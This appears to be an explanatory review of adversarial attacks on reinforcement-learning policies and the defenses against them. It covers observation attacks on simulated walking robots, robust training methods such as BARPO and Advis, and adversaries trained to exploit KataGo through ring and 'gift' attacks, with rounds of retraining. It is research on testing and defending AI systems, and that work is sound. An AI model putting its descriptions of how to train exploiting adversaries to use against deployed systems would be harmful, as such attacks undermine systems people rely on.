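The theory probably suits Atari better than walking, because changing pixels by one brightness level will hardly ever make one moment of a game look like another that calls for a different move. In the walking tasks, attackers could shift every coordinate of the robots' observations by 0.05 to 0.15 on a normalized scale, and the robots have to balance, so such confusion is probably more common.

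### How adversarial training gets stuck

Even if one policy is best both with and without an attack, training may not find it. Policy-gradient methods improve a policy in small steps and stop when no small step helps. Li and colleagues argue that a strong adversary creates many more of these stopping points, and that the policies there are robust but perform poorly.

They show this with a task that has only two states, one bad and one good, and two actions:

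| State | Action | Reward | Chance of being in the good state next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1 | −0.45 | 30% |
| Bad | 2 | −0.10 | 1% |
| Good | 1 | 0.50 | 80% |
| Good | 2 | 0.50 | 1% |

The best policy always takes action 1, giving up some reward to leave the bad state and then staying in the good one. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a random starting state, it earns 1.03. An attacker who can make each state look like the other does no harm, because the policy takes the same action in both.

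Suppose training starts from a policy of always taking action 2, which earns −0.65. Ordinary training can improve this policy by first learning to take action 1 in the good state, which raises the reward to 0.23, and then learning to take it in the bad state as well, which raises the reward to 1.03.

The adversary blocks that route by swapping the two observations. An agent that has learned to take action 1 only when it sees the good state then loses reward by leaving the bad state and immediately leaves the good one, for a reward of −2.09. Raising the probability of action 1 from zero in both states together doesn't work either, at least in small steps, because the reward falls to about −0.94 before it starts to improve. So the agent stays with action 2. In the researchers' simulation, about a third of starting policies got stuck at a poor policy like this.

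A two-state example can't prove that the same thing happens to a walking robot. But Li and colleagues also trained agents against a weaker adversary, using a method called BARPO. These agents earned more reward on all four robots, both without an attack and under the worst attack. At least part of the loss in their main comparison was therefore avoidable.

### Advis, and a much larger set of attackers

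A method from September 2026 avoids training on false observations altogether. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, introduce Advis, which estimates the damage from attacks using the episodes that ordinary training has already collected. For each action the agent took, convex relaxation gives the probability $\pi_{wc}$ that it would have had under the worst false observation. That is the lowest possible probability for a good action and the highest for a bad one. Advis then reweights the total reward $R_i$ of each of $N$ episodes:

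$$\hat J_{wc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\prod_t \frac{\pi_{wc}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}\right] R_i$$

Suppose an episode depended on three good actions, each with a probability of 0.5 normally and 0.4 under attack. The ratio for each action is 0.8, so the episode's weight is $0.8^3$, or about 0.51, and it counts about half as much. Multiplying ratios over a thousand steps would give weights that are either near zero or enormous, so Advis works with short stretches of each episode. Training adds a term that rewards a high worst-case estimate or penalizes the gap between that estimate and the ordinary reward.

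The researchers tested every agent against 2,328 trained attackers, while earlier papers typically used 30 to 200. They had found that the attacker settings most damaging to one kind of agent often do little to another, so testing with only a few attackers can make an agent look safer than it is. Each entry below gives the reward without an attack, then the lowest reward under any of the attackers. ATLA appears in its original form and in a version that trains with the PA-AD attacker. Radial uses a bound on the worst-case loss in training.

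| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| ATLA with PA-AD | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

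Advis has the highest worst-case reward on all three robots. Without an attack, it has the lowest reward on Hopper and the second lowest on Walker2d. The table doesn't include an ordinary PPO agent, so it doesn't show how much reward robust training gives up in total. Advis earns more on average than the best method without an attack only if attacks occur in more than about 17% of episodes on HalfCheetah, 47% on Walker2d and 68% on Hopper. The researchers chose each method's settings mainly for its worst case, so other settings might have lost less reward without an attack.

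The defense WocaR-RL got a negative reward on HalfCheetah in the tests by Andam and colleagues, whereas its worst result there in the tests by Li and colleagues was 2,270. Andam and colleagues used a larger set of attackers, which may explain some of this difference, but they also left out the smoothness penalty that WocaR-RL normally includes, so the two agents aren't the same.

On Walker2d, the ranking depends on how thoroughly the attacker searches. Advis beats the smoothness penalty when results are averaged over the most damaging 1% or 2% of attackers, but the smoothness penalty does better when the average covers the most damaging 5% or 10%. The smoothness penalty also scores about 1,500 higher when there is no attack.

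### Does robust training help when nobody attacks?

Robust training sometimes also improves performance when there is no attack. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training made image classifiers more accurate on unaltered pictures when there were few training examples, especially for handwritten digits, because the altered pictures served as extra training data. With more training examples the benefit shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained classifiers became less accurate than the ordinary ones.

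Something similar may happen with robots that are hard to train. When Zhang and colleagues added their smoothness penalty to PPO, Humanoid's reward without an attack rose from 5,271 to 6,624. With another algorithm, DDPG, the penalty raised the reward from 1,870 to 4,540 on Walker2d and from 1,487 to 2,254 on Ant, but lowered it slightly on Hopper. The ordinary DDPG agents were weak on the two robots that improved, so the penalty may have helped mostly by making training more stable.

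The best evidence about changes in the environment comes from RARL, whose agents coped better than ordinarily trained ones with altered mass and friction. But RARL's adversary applies forces to the robot's body, so the benefits may not carry over to agents trained on false observations. As Li and colleagues point out, an agent that reacts smoothly to small changes in its observations has no particular protection when the same action starts to have different effects. They didn't test changes in mass or friction, so their comparison doesn't show whether the agents that lost half their reward became any better at handling such changes.

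## Can one policy do well both with and without an attacker?

Li and colleagues' walking robots lost 32% to 72% of their normal reward when trained against the strongest adversary. Other methods are meant to reduce this loss by weakening the adversary, by considering the worst case only when the agent acts, or by switching between policies as the agent finds out what it is facing.

### Training against a weaker adversary

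In the adversarial training that lost so much reward, the adversary looks for the false observation that hurts the agent most. Li and colleagues gave the adversary in BARPO a different goal. For each true state $s$, it picks the observation that changes the agent's action probabilities most, as measured by the KL divergence:

$$\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)$$

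The agent then learns to act well on that observation. Some of these changes hurt the agent and others help it, so the adversary is weaker overall.

The two-state task that trapped adversarial training shows how BARPO's adversary differs from the strongest one. An agent that always takes action 2 earns −0.65. If it learns to take action 1 when it sees the bad state, the strongest adversary shows it the true states, and its reward drops to −2.09. BARPO's adversary swaps the two states instead, because that changes the agent's behavior most. The agent then takes action 1 in the good state, which raises its reward to 0.23. From there it can learn to take action 1 for the other observation too, and reach the best reward of 1.03.

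Compared with adversarial training, this change alone raised the robots' reward by 75% to 156% without an attack and by 4% to 209% under the worst attack. The full method also includes some ordinary training on true observations. Each entry below gives its reward without an attack, then under the worst of six attacks.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Smoothness penalty | WocaR-RL | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
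| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,629 / 1,171 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 4,069 / 1,830 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

BARPO beats ordinary PPO on Hopper and Walker2d even without an attack. On the other two robots, its average reward exceeds PPO's once attacks occur in about 6% of episodes, whereas the threshold for adversarial training was 44% to 74%. But the older smoothness penalty also does well by this measure, breaking even with PPO at an attack frequency of 14% on HalfCheetah and below 1% on the other robots. BARPO's clearest advantage over the penalty is on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, where its reward under attack is more than twice as high.

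BARPO agents still lose 34% to 64% of their reward under the worst attack, and a wider search might find worse attacks.

### Attacks that leave the task solvable

An attack that is harmless in one place can make the task impossible in another. A robot on open ground can cope with a badly wrong position reading, but the same error on a narrow bridge will make it fall off. In January 2026, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proposed adjusting the strength of the attack to the situation. They allow an attack only if an agent that has adapted to it can still earn enough:

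$$Q_{\text{attack}}(s,a) \;\ge\; Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[Q_{\text{normal}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big]$$

The three values are the best long-run rewards possible under this attack, under the strongest attack and under no attack. If an action is worth 100 normally and 20 under the strongest attack, $\alpha = 0.6$ rules out any attack that reduces the action's value below 68.

The choice of $\alpha$ sets the balance between normal and worst-case performance. Schott and colleagues show that the agent learns to prefer a safer action when the gain in worst-case value exceeds roughly $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss in normal value. This is the break-even point when the strongest attack occurs with frequency $1-\alpha$, so training with $\alpha = 0.6$ weighs actions roughly as if that attack occurred 40% of the time.

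In practice, an extra critic estimates how much reward a slowly updated copy of the agent would get at each attack strength. At every step, the method tests 40 strengths and finds the largest one that meets the condition. It then draws the actual strength from a distribution where only 1% of draws exceed that limit.

Schott and colleagues trained a HalfCheetah agent normally for 20 million steps, then under attack for another 30 million. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength did well only near that strength. The agent trained with $\alpha = 0.6$ earned more reward than agents trained at random strengths, both without an attack and at every strength of the main attack. In tests with other attacks, some of the specialized agents slightly beat it at particular strengths. The experiment covered one robot, with three runs per setting. Its attacks used gradients or random noise and didn't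 include trained attackers, which caused most of the damage in Li and colleagues' tests.

### Being cautious only when acting

*Q-learning* estimates the long-run value $Q(s,a)$ of each action in each state, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest value in the state it sees. Xiaolin Sun and Zizhan Zheng introduced a pessimistic version in 2024. The agent keeps a list $M$ of the states it might really be in, and at each step it does the following:

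1. It removes from $M$ every state that the attacker could not have disguised as the current observation.
2. It takes the action with the highest worst-case value, $\max_a \min_{m \in M} Q(m,a)$.
3. It replaces each state left in $M$ with the states that this action could lead to.

The original method uses the worst case over $M$ both to act and to learn the values. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (November 2026) separated these two uses in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*. They learned one set of values with the pessimistic formula and another with the ordinary formula, collecting data under attack for both. They then tested each set with both the worst-case and the normal rule for acting.

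Venkatesh and colleagues' main test was a 5 × 5 grid where each step subtracts 1 from the agent's score, reaching the gold adds 10 and hitting the bomb subtracts 10. The attacker can shift the agent's apparent position by one square. An episode can last 1,000 steps, so an agent that wanders in circles scores about −1,000. They trained 500 agents per method and tested them against 21 trained attackers. The last column shows the average of the agents' lowest scores, each taken over the 21 attackers and the case with no attacker.

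| Values learned | Rule for acting | No attacker | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | Normal | 7 | −969 |
| Pessimistic formula | Worst-case | −687 | −744 |
| Pessimistic formula | Normal | −15 | −976 |
| Ordinary formula, data under attack | Worst-case | −732 | −848 |
| Ordinary formula, data under attack | Normal | 7 | −950 |

Most of the robustness came from the rule for choosing actions. Switching to the worst-case rule raised the lowest score for 90% of agents with pessimistic values and 76% of those with ordinary values. When both kinds of agent used the worst-case rule, those with pessimistic values scored better in 65% of cases. Training on data collected under attack did little by itself.

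The worst-case rule was far too cautious when there was no attacker. Even with unaltered observations, the agent had to allow for being on any of 3.6 squares on average, and near the bomb almost any move looks dangerous from at least one of them. About 70% of these episodes ran to the step limit. Of the 500 agents with pessimistic values, 268 scored lower with no attacker than with any of the 21 attackers.

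Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that the map is too small for an attack of one whole square. On a continuous version of the grid with smaller shifts, pessimism reduced the score without an attacker much less. Pessimistic agents scored 3.7 there, compared with 4.1 for ordinary agents. Against a trained attacker, the pessimistic agents scored 1.3 and the ordinary agents scored −18.1. With these scores, pessimistic agents do better on average if an attacker is present more than about 2% of the time.

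The rule can even work without new training. In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart, two simple attacks cut the average score of ordinary agents from 500 to about 300. When the same agents used the worst-case rule, they still averaged the full 500. But the researchers used the exact equations of motion to update $M$, and each decision took about 34 times as long. In a small test with two agents, doubling the permitted shift cut the lowest average score from 500 to 140.

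They suggest a compromise in which the agent uses the worst-case rule only when $M$ is large or the two best actions are nearly tied. But the size of $M$ may be a poor signal. On the grid, it averaged 3.6 squares without an attacker and 2.5 under attack, so an agent that relied on it would be more cautious when nobody was attacking.

### Switching among several policies

An agent can also carry several policies and learn which one suits the current attacker. In *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) trained a small set of *non-dominated* policies. A policy is dominated if some random mix of the others earns at least as much against every attack. Training starts with one policy. Each new policy is trained alongside an attacker, which is trained to maximize the new policy's advantage over the best existing one, so that the new policy fills the largest gap in the set.

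In use, the agent draws one policy for each episode with an algorithm called EXP3. The algorithm divides the reward from each episode by the probability of having drawn that policy, which makes up for policies it rarely tries. It then gives each policy a probability that rises exponentially with its total. With $K$ policies and episodes of $H$ steps earning at most 1 each, the average shortfall from the best policy in the set after $T$ episodes is at most

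$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K \log K}{T}}$$

With five policies and 800 episodes, this is 20% of the maximum reward. In the experiments, the agent found the best policy within about 800 episodes. The table compares the set of five with WocaR-RL, the strongest single policy tested under attack. Each entry gives the reward without an attack, then under the worst of four attacks.

| Robot | WocaR-RL | Five policies |
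|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 / 2,390 | 3,652 / 2,526 |
| Walker2d | 4,156 / 2,722 | 6,319 / 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 / 4,269 | 7,095 / 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 / 3,164 | 5,769 / 4,312 |

The five policies did better in every comparison, and three did almost as well as five under the strongest attack. Training took about twice as long as for the single policies. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary agent, so we can't tell how much normal reward is lost by using the set. Liu and colleagues also prove that a small set isn't always enough. In some problems with only two states and $H$ steps, coming close to the best reward against every attack takes at least $2^H$ policies, or about a million for 20 steps.

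In *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) object that a self-driving car can't take hundreds of episodes to adapt, because it must adapt before it crashes. Their agent instead updates its beliefs about the true state at every step. Its training rewards good performance and penalizes the estimated loss from acting on false observations.

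Other researchers have also used policies that adapt during use. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) applies policy switching to drones, on the grounds that a fixed defense can't respond to an attacker who changes tactics. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) trains a model to adapt from its record of recent rounds while an attacker falsifies the rewards. The version trained against adaptive attackers did better against them but slightly worse against attackers that didn't adapt.

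### Bandit algorithms for both worlds

Choosing among policies by their past results is a *multi-armed bandit* problem. In each round $t$, a player picks one of $K$ actions, $i_t$, and sees only the loss $\ell_t(i_t)$ from that action. The player's *regret* after $T$ rounds is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(i_t) \;-\; \min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(i)$$

Regret is the total loss minus the loss of the single action that turned out best. Over $T$ rounds, good algorithms keep expected regret to about $\log T$ if the losses are random with fixed averages, but the best possible rate is about $\sqrt{T}$ if an adversary sets the losses. EXP3 is designed for adversaries, though Liu and colleagues note that algorithms for random rewards can also work if the attacker never changes.

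A *best-of-both-worlds* algorithm achieves both rates without knowing which case it faces. The best known comes from *Tsallis-INF* (2018) by Julian Zimmert and Yevgeny Seldin. For losses between 0 and 1, one version chooses the probabilities $p_i$ in round $t$ to minimize

$$\sum_i p_i \hat L_i \;-\; 4\sqrt{t}\,\sum_i \sqrt{p_i}$$

Here $\hat L_i$ is the estimated total loss of action $i$ so far, and the second term favors spreading probability across the actions. If an action's average loss is $\Delta$ higher than the best action's, the probability of choosing it falls to about $4/(\Delta^2 t)$ in round $t$. Each try adds $\Delta$ of extra loss on average, so all the tries up to round $T$ add about $(4/\Delta)\ln T$. The probability never reaches zero, so the algorithm can detect if the action improves later.

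The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) proves explicit bounds, where $L$ is the largest possible loss in one round and $\Delta_i$ is the gap for action $i$:

$$\text{adversarial: } 32L\sqrt{(K-1)T} \qquad\qquad \text{random: } 256L^2\sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0}\frac{1+\ln T}{\Delta_i}$$

With two actions, $L = 1$ and a gap of 0.5, increasing the number of rounds from 1 million to 100 million raises the first bound from 32,000 to 320,000, but the second only from about 7,600 to 9,900.

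In Zimmert and Seldin's simulations with random losses averaging close to 0.5, their algorithm, which also protects against adversaries, did only slightly worse than Thompson sampling, a standard method for random losses. It did much better than all its competitors when an adversary could vary the losses but had to keep the gaps between actions fixed. *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (2021) gives a regret bound for the case in between, where an adversary can alter random losses by a total of at most $C$. If there is a single best action, these changes add to the bound roughly the square root of the product of $C$ and the regret for purely random losses.

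### When the opponent reacts

As the guard example showed, ordinary regret is misleading when the adversary responds to past actions. Arora and colleagues write the loss in round $t$ as a function $f_t$ of all the actions so far, $x_1, \dots, x_t$. Ordinary regret and policy regret then compare the player's total loss with different quantities:

$$\text{ordinary: } \min_y \sum_t f_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},y) \qquad\qquad \text{policy: } \min_y \sum_t f_t(y,\dots,y)$$

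Ordinary regret is calculated as if the player had secretly taken a different action while the adversary kept reacting to the real ones. This made the guard's regret look far too high, but it can also make regret look too low. Suppose whenever the player takes a certain action, the adversary imposes the maximum loss on every action in the next round. A player who keeps taking that action suffers the maximum loss in almost every round, but the regret stays close to zero because every alternative looks just as bad.

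EXP3 can fail in this way. Arora and colleagues describe an adversary that copies EXP3's calculations and sets each action's loss equal to its current probability in those calculations. With two actions, EXP3 ends up choosing evenly between them and loses 0.5 a round. A player who always took the same action would lose less and less, because that action's probability in the copied calculations would keep falling. Liu and colleagues' guarantee has the same gap, since it compares policies against the attacks that actually occurred.

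Repeating each action for a batch of $\tau$ rounds still works against an adversary that remembers only the last $m$ rounds. The player then makes only $T/\tau$ decisions, so regret that would grow like $\sqrt{T}$ becomes $\tau\sqrt{T/\tau} = \sqrt{T\tau}$. The adversary's reactions to the previous batch add at most $m$ per batch, or $mT/\tau$ in total. Setting $\tau$ to about $T^{1/3}$ makes both terms grow like $T^{2/3}$. The player adapts more slowly, because it has to keep each choice long enough for the adversary to forget the one before.

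### Baiting a policy that switches

An attacker who knows that the agent adapts can hold off until the agent shifts to a less robust policy, and then attack. Liu and colleagues tested attackers that switched on and off, either on a schedule or at random, and found that an agent choosing among five policies earned more reward on average than agents with a single robust policy. But these attackers ignored which policy the agent was favoring, so the experiments did not test this strategy.

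Suppose the guard with two sites switches between always standing at the small site and using the 0.625 mix. The attacker keeps to the old 30% habit for 1,000 nights, and the small-site policy builds up a lead of 750 over the mix. Once the guard relies on that policy, the attacker starts hitting the large site every night. The mix needs 120 nights to catch up, during which the guard loses 10 a night. The guard's total loss over the 1,120 nights is 4,200, the same as under the mix, so the attacker gains nothing by waiting.

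Better timing does help the attacker. If the guard always uses whichever policy has the better record, the attacker can attack the large site only on nights when the guard uses the small-site policy, and follow the old habit on other nights. The two policies' records then stay roughly tied, the guard uses the small-site policy on about 11% of nights, and the average loss is about 4.4.

EXP3 and Tsallis-INF prevent this by drawing the policy at random, as long as the attacker can't see the draw. Ordinary regret has a useful interpretation here, although *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* argues that it has no natural one against an adaptive adversary. The mix loses 3.75 a night however the attacker reacts, so low regret compared with the mix keeps the guard's average loss near or below 3.75.

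This protection can take a long time to work. If the loss on a single night can be as high as 10, the guard needs about 100,000 nights under the textbook bound to be sure of an average loss within 1 of 3.75. If it can be as high as 1,000, the guard needs about a billion nights. The algorithms usually do better than their bounds, but they can still suffer a very large loss early on.

The argument also assumes that damage doesn't carry over from one round to the next. The trained adversaries in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation Against an Adaptive Adversary* used early requests to make a firm sell stock it would need later. A firm that changes its policy after noticing the losses can't get that stock back.

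## What happens when a new opponent is trained against a finished policy?

Most trained policies stop learning once they are in use. Anyone who can run a copy of one can practice against it for as long as they like, and it will keep making the same mistakes. A *fresh adversary* is an opponent trained or retrained against a policy that is already fixed.

In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained new opponents against simulated humanoids that had learned contests such as wrestling by playing against copies of themselves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues write in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that an adversary in such simulations can often win just by provoking small changes in its opponent's movements. But the humanoids were less skilled than people, so better training might have removed the weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore attacked a program that was far better at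 Go than any human.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead. Search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

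There were two reasons to expect KataGo to withstand a new opponent. It was trained by self-play, and idealized versions of self-play converge to an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit. Also, a Go adversary can only place stones or pass, whereas the attackers of the walking robots could falsify what the robots observed.

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary as follows:

1. They froze KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its internal weights.
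2. The adversary started with a random network, played against KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it learned to beat KataGo instead of imitating it.
3. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A program in self-play would use its own.
4. The adversary first faced an early version of KataGo with no search. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a later version or one with more search.

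Wang and colleagues' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a hard-coded rule about when KataGo could pass, then ran the attack again.

The second adversary exploits a deeper weakness by building a small group of stones, letting KataGo surround it with a large ring, and then surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, as almost any amateur would, but its estimated chance of winning stays high until long after the ring is lost. This adversary won over 97% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits and 72% with 10 million. Training it took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

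The adversary is otherwise a poor player, and amateurs beat it easily. CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023) describes how an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat KataGo in 2022, and lists other strong Go programs with a similar weakness.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, offered an explanation in a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. He suspected that the network estimates a group's safety by passing counts of empty neighboring points from stone to stone, a shortcut that works in more than 99.9% of cases but fails on rings. Rings are so rare in self-play that training does little to push the network toward a better method. Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right.

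### Practicing on known attacks

To remedy this, Wu began starting a small share of KataGo's self-play games from positions that already contain rings in December 2022. The share was 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. Within two months, KataGo's judgment of many such positions had changed dramatically and was still improving.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The new versions of KataGo no longer lost to the original adversary. But when the researchers retrained that adversary against the defended program, using 8% of the defense's compute, its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. They don't report the amount of search for that figure. At 4,096 visits, a retrained adversary won 65% of games against the version from December 2023.

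Another adversary, trained from an early version of the original, found an attack that doesn't use rings. It sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones as if it could recapture part of the loss. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but far fewer with more search.

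In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the ring attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attack's from 91% to 0% at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older adversary against the May version for the equivalent of another 293 days on one V100 GPU. The adversary learned to build bigger, longer rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

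The defense worked against every attack it had covered, but KataGo failed to learn the general idea of a ring. A person who understands one of these attacks can apply that idea to all of them.

### Nine rounds of attack and defense

In each round of their second defense, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against a frozen copy of the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against a frozen copy of the updated KataGo. This resembles the alternating training used for robots, except that each side trained for much longer per turn. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its general skill.

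Each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, and it still beat earlier adversaries. The nine defenses took 282 GPU-days in total, about one-eighteenth of the 5,114 used for the nine attacks.

The ninth adversary, which trained against the final version of KataGo, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training took 7,337 GPU-days, including the original attack and all nine rounds. That is 26% of the defender's 28,296 GPU-days, which cover KataGo's original training and every adversary it practiced against. The last round alone took 1,005 GPU-days, less than 4% of the defender's total.

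An outsider wouldn't normally have the earlier adversaries or the intermediate versions of KataGo that those adversaries trained against. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries with access only to the final version. The first leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture. Using 5% of the defender's compute, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. The second begins by passing several times. Using 9% of the defender's compute, it won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. All of these adversaries, including those from the nine rounds, used some form of ring.

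The defense clearly helped KataGo against new opponents when the program searched deeply, but hardly at all when it searched little. After 500 GPU-days of training, the first new opponent was winning more than 60% of games against KataGo at 256 visits. The original adversary had needed more training than that to learn to exploit the undefended program.

### Changing the network

KataGo used a *convolutional* network, in which each layer combines information from neighboring points on the board. Wu's explanation suggests that this design might be partly to blame, because recognizing that a chain of stones closes into a ring requires a view of the whole board. For their third defense, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, which can relate any part of the board to any other in a single layer. The program won two of three games against professionals.

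The transformer had the same weakness. Without retraining, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and after retraining it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer also became more vulnerable to ring attacks as it became stronger, as did a convolutional network trained the same way for comparison. The researchers suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions in which its strategy fails, although a much deeper transformer might still do better.

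Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report a more encouraging result for ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They had the original adversary play on from 24 positions in which a ring was already forming. The adversary succeeded in 70% of games against a purely convolutional network and 24% against ResTNet. ResTNet also won 61% of ordinary games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 54% for the convolutional network.

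ResTNet's higher playing strength is good evidence for its design, but the lower attack success rate is little evidence of its robustness. Ju and colleagues used an adversary that had learned to beat KataGo and did not retrain it against ResTNet. KataGo's own defense had also cut this adversary's win rate to zero, but retraining the adversary restored it.

KataGo has since moved to transformers. Its May 2026 release added experimental support for training them, and transformer networks for general use followed. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports significantly stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Those gains are in ordinary play, and there doesn't seem to be a published test of a fresh adversary against these networks. In Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits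 of Go AI*, Wu still includes circular groups among the weaknesses he discusses.

### What the defenses bought, and what they cost

The table collects the results from Tseng and colleagues, who include the earlier figures from Wang and colleagues for comparison. Compute is the adversary's total as a share of the defender's total. (For the original attack it is 10% here, because Tseng and colleagues estimate KataGo's training compute differently.)

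| Defender | Adversary | Defender's visits | Adversary wins | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| | | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| Known positions, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
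| | | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | First outsider | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | Second outsider | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The defenses mainly increased the compute needed for an attack. Beating the undefended KataGo 97% of the time at 4,096 visits took 2,223 GPU-days. Beating the May 2024 version 75% of the time took 3,671, and beating the nine-round version 59% of the time took 7,337. Retraining the adversary against the transformer took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the transformer itself. That ratio of attack to training compute is high only because the transformer's training was so short, so it is weak evidence of a successful defense.

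These figures are for an automated attacker starting from scratch. People can sometimes copy an attack once they have seen it. Pelrine, a co-author of the study, needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce one ring attack on the December 2023 version at 512 visits. He reproduced the bigger ring on his third attempt, against the same version at 4,096 visits. He also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits and found that attack the easiest.

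Some defenses weaken ordinary play more than others. Playing Go well doesn't inherently conflict with being hard to exploit, since a perfect player would do both, but a network with limited training has to split it between the two. The nine-round version was 107 Elo points weaker than the undefended one at 4,096 visits and lost 66% of games against it. (Elo is a rating scale on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of games.) KataGo's official training used far fewer games with known attacks, and the program kept getting stronger. Any loss of strength there must have been small, but nobody can measure it without an identical network trained only on ordinary games.

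The break-even formula gives a rough threshold for when the nine-round defense is worthwhile. Suppose KataGo uses 4,096 visits and its ordinary opponents are as strong as its undefended version. The undefended program then wins 50% of its ordinary games and the defended one 34%, a loss of 16 points. Against the strongest adversary known for each, the undefended program wins 3% and the defended one 41%, a gain of 38 points. The defense raises the overall win rate if attackers account for more than about 30% of opponents. If attackers can do no better than the two outsiders, the threshold is about 15%.

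Against people, the threshold is close to zero because the defended program would win nearly every ordinary game with or without the missing 107 points. Its estimated rating is 5,017, while the highest rating any human had reached was 3,877.

### How to test a finished policy

Let $W(\alpha, \pi)$ be the share of games that adversary $\alpha$ wins against policy $\pi$. What the policy's owner wants to know is the highest value of $W$ over every possible adversary. A test can only give the highest value over the set $\mathcal{A}$ of adversaries that someone has actually tried:

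$$\max_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} W(\alpha,\pi) \;\le\; \max_{\text{all } \alpha} W(\alpha,\pi)$$

Testing a policy against last year's attack covers only one opponent, which was chosen to beat a different policy. KataGo's 0% loss rate against the original adversary was measured correctly, but it underestimated the worst-case loss rate at 4,096 visits by at least 65 percentage points. Training a new adversary against the finished policy gives a much better estimate, because the training searches for that policy's own weaknesses. The estimate is still optimistic, since the search may miss a worse weakness. For language-model agents, *AutoDojo* (2026) provides a benchmark that repeats its search for attacks against each new defense.

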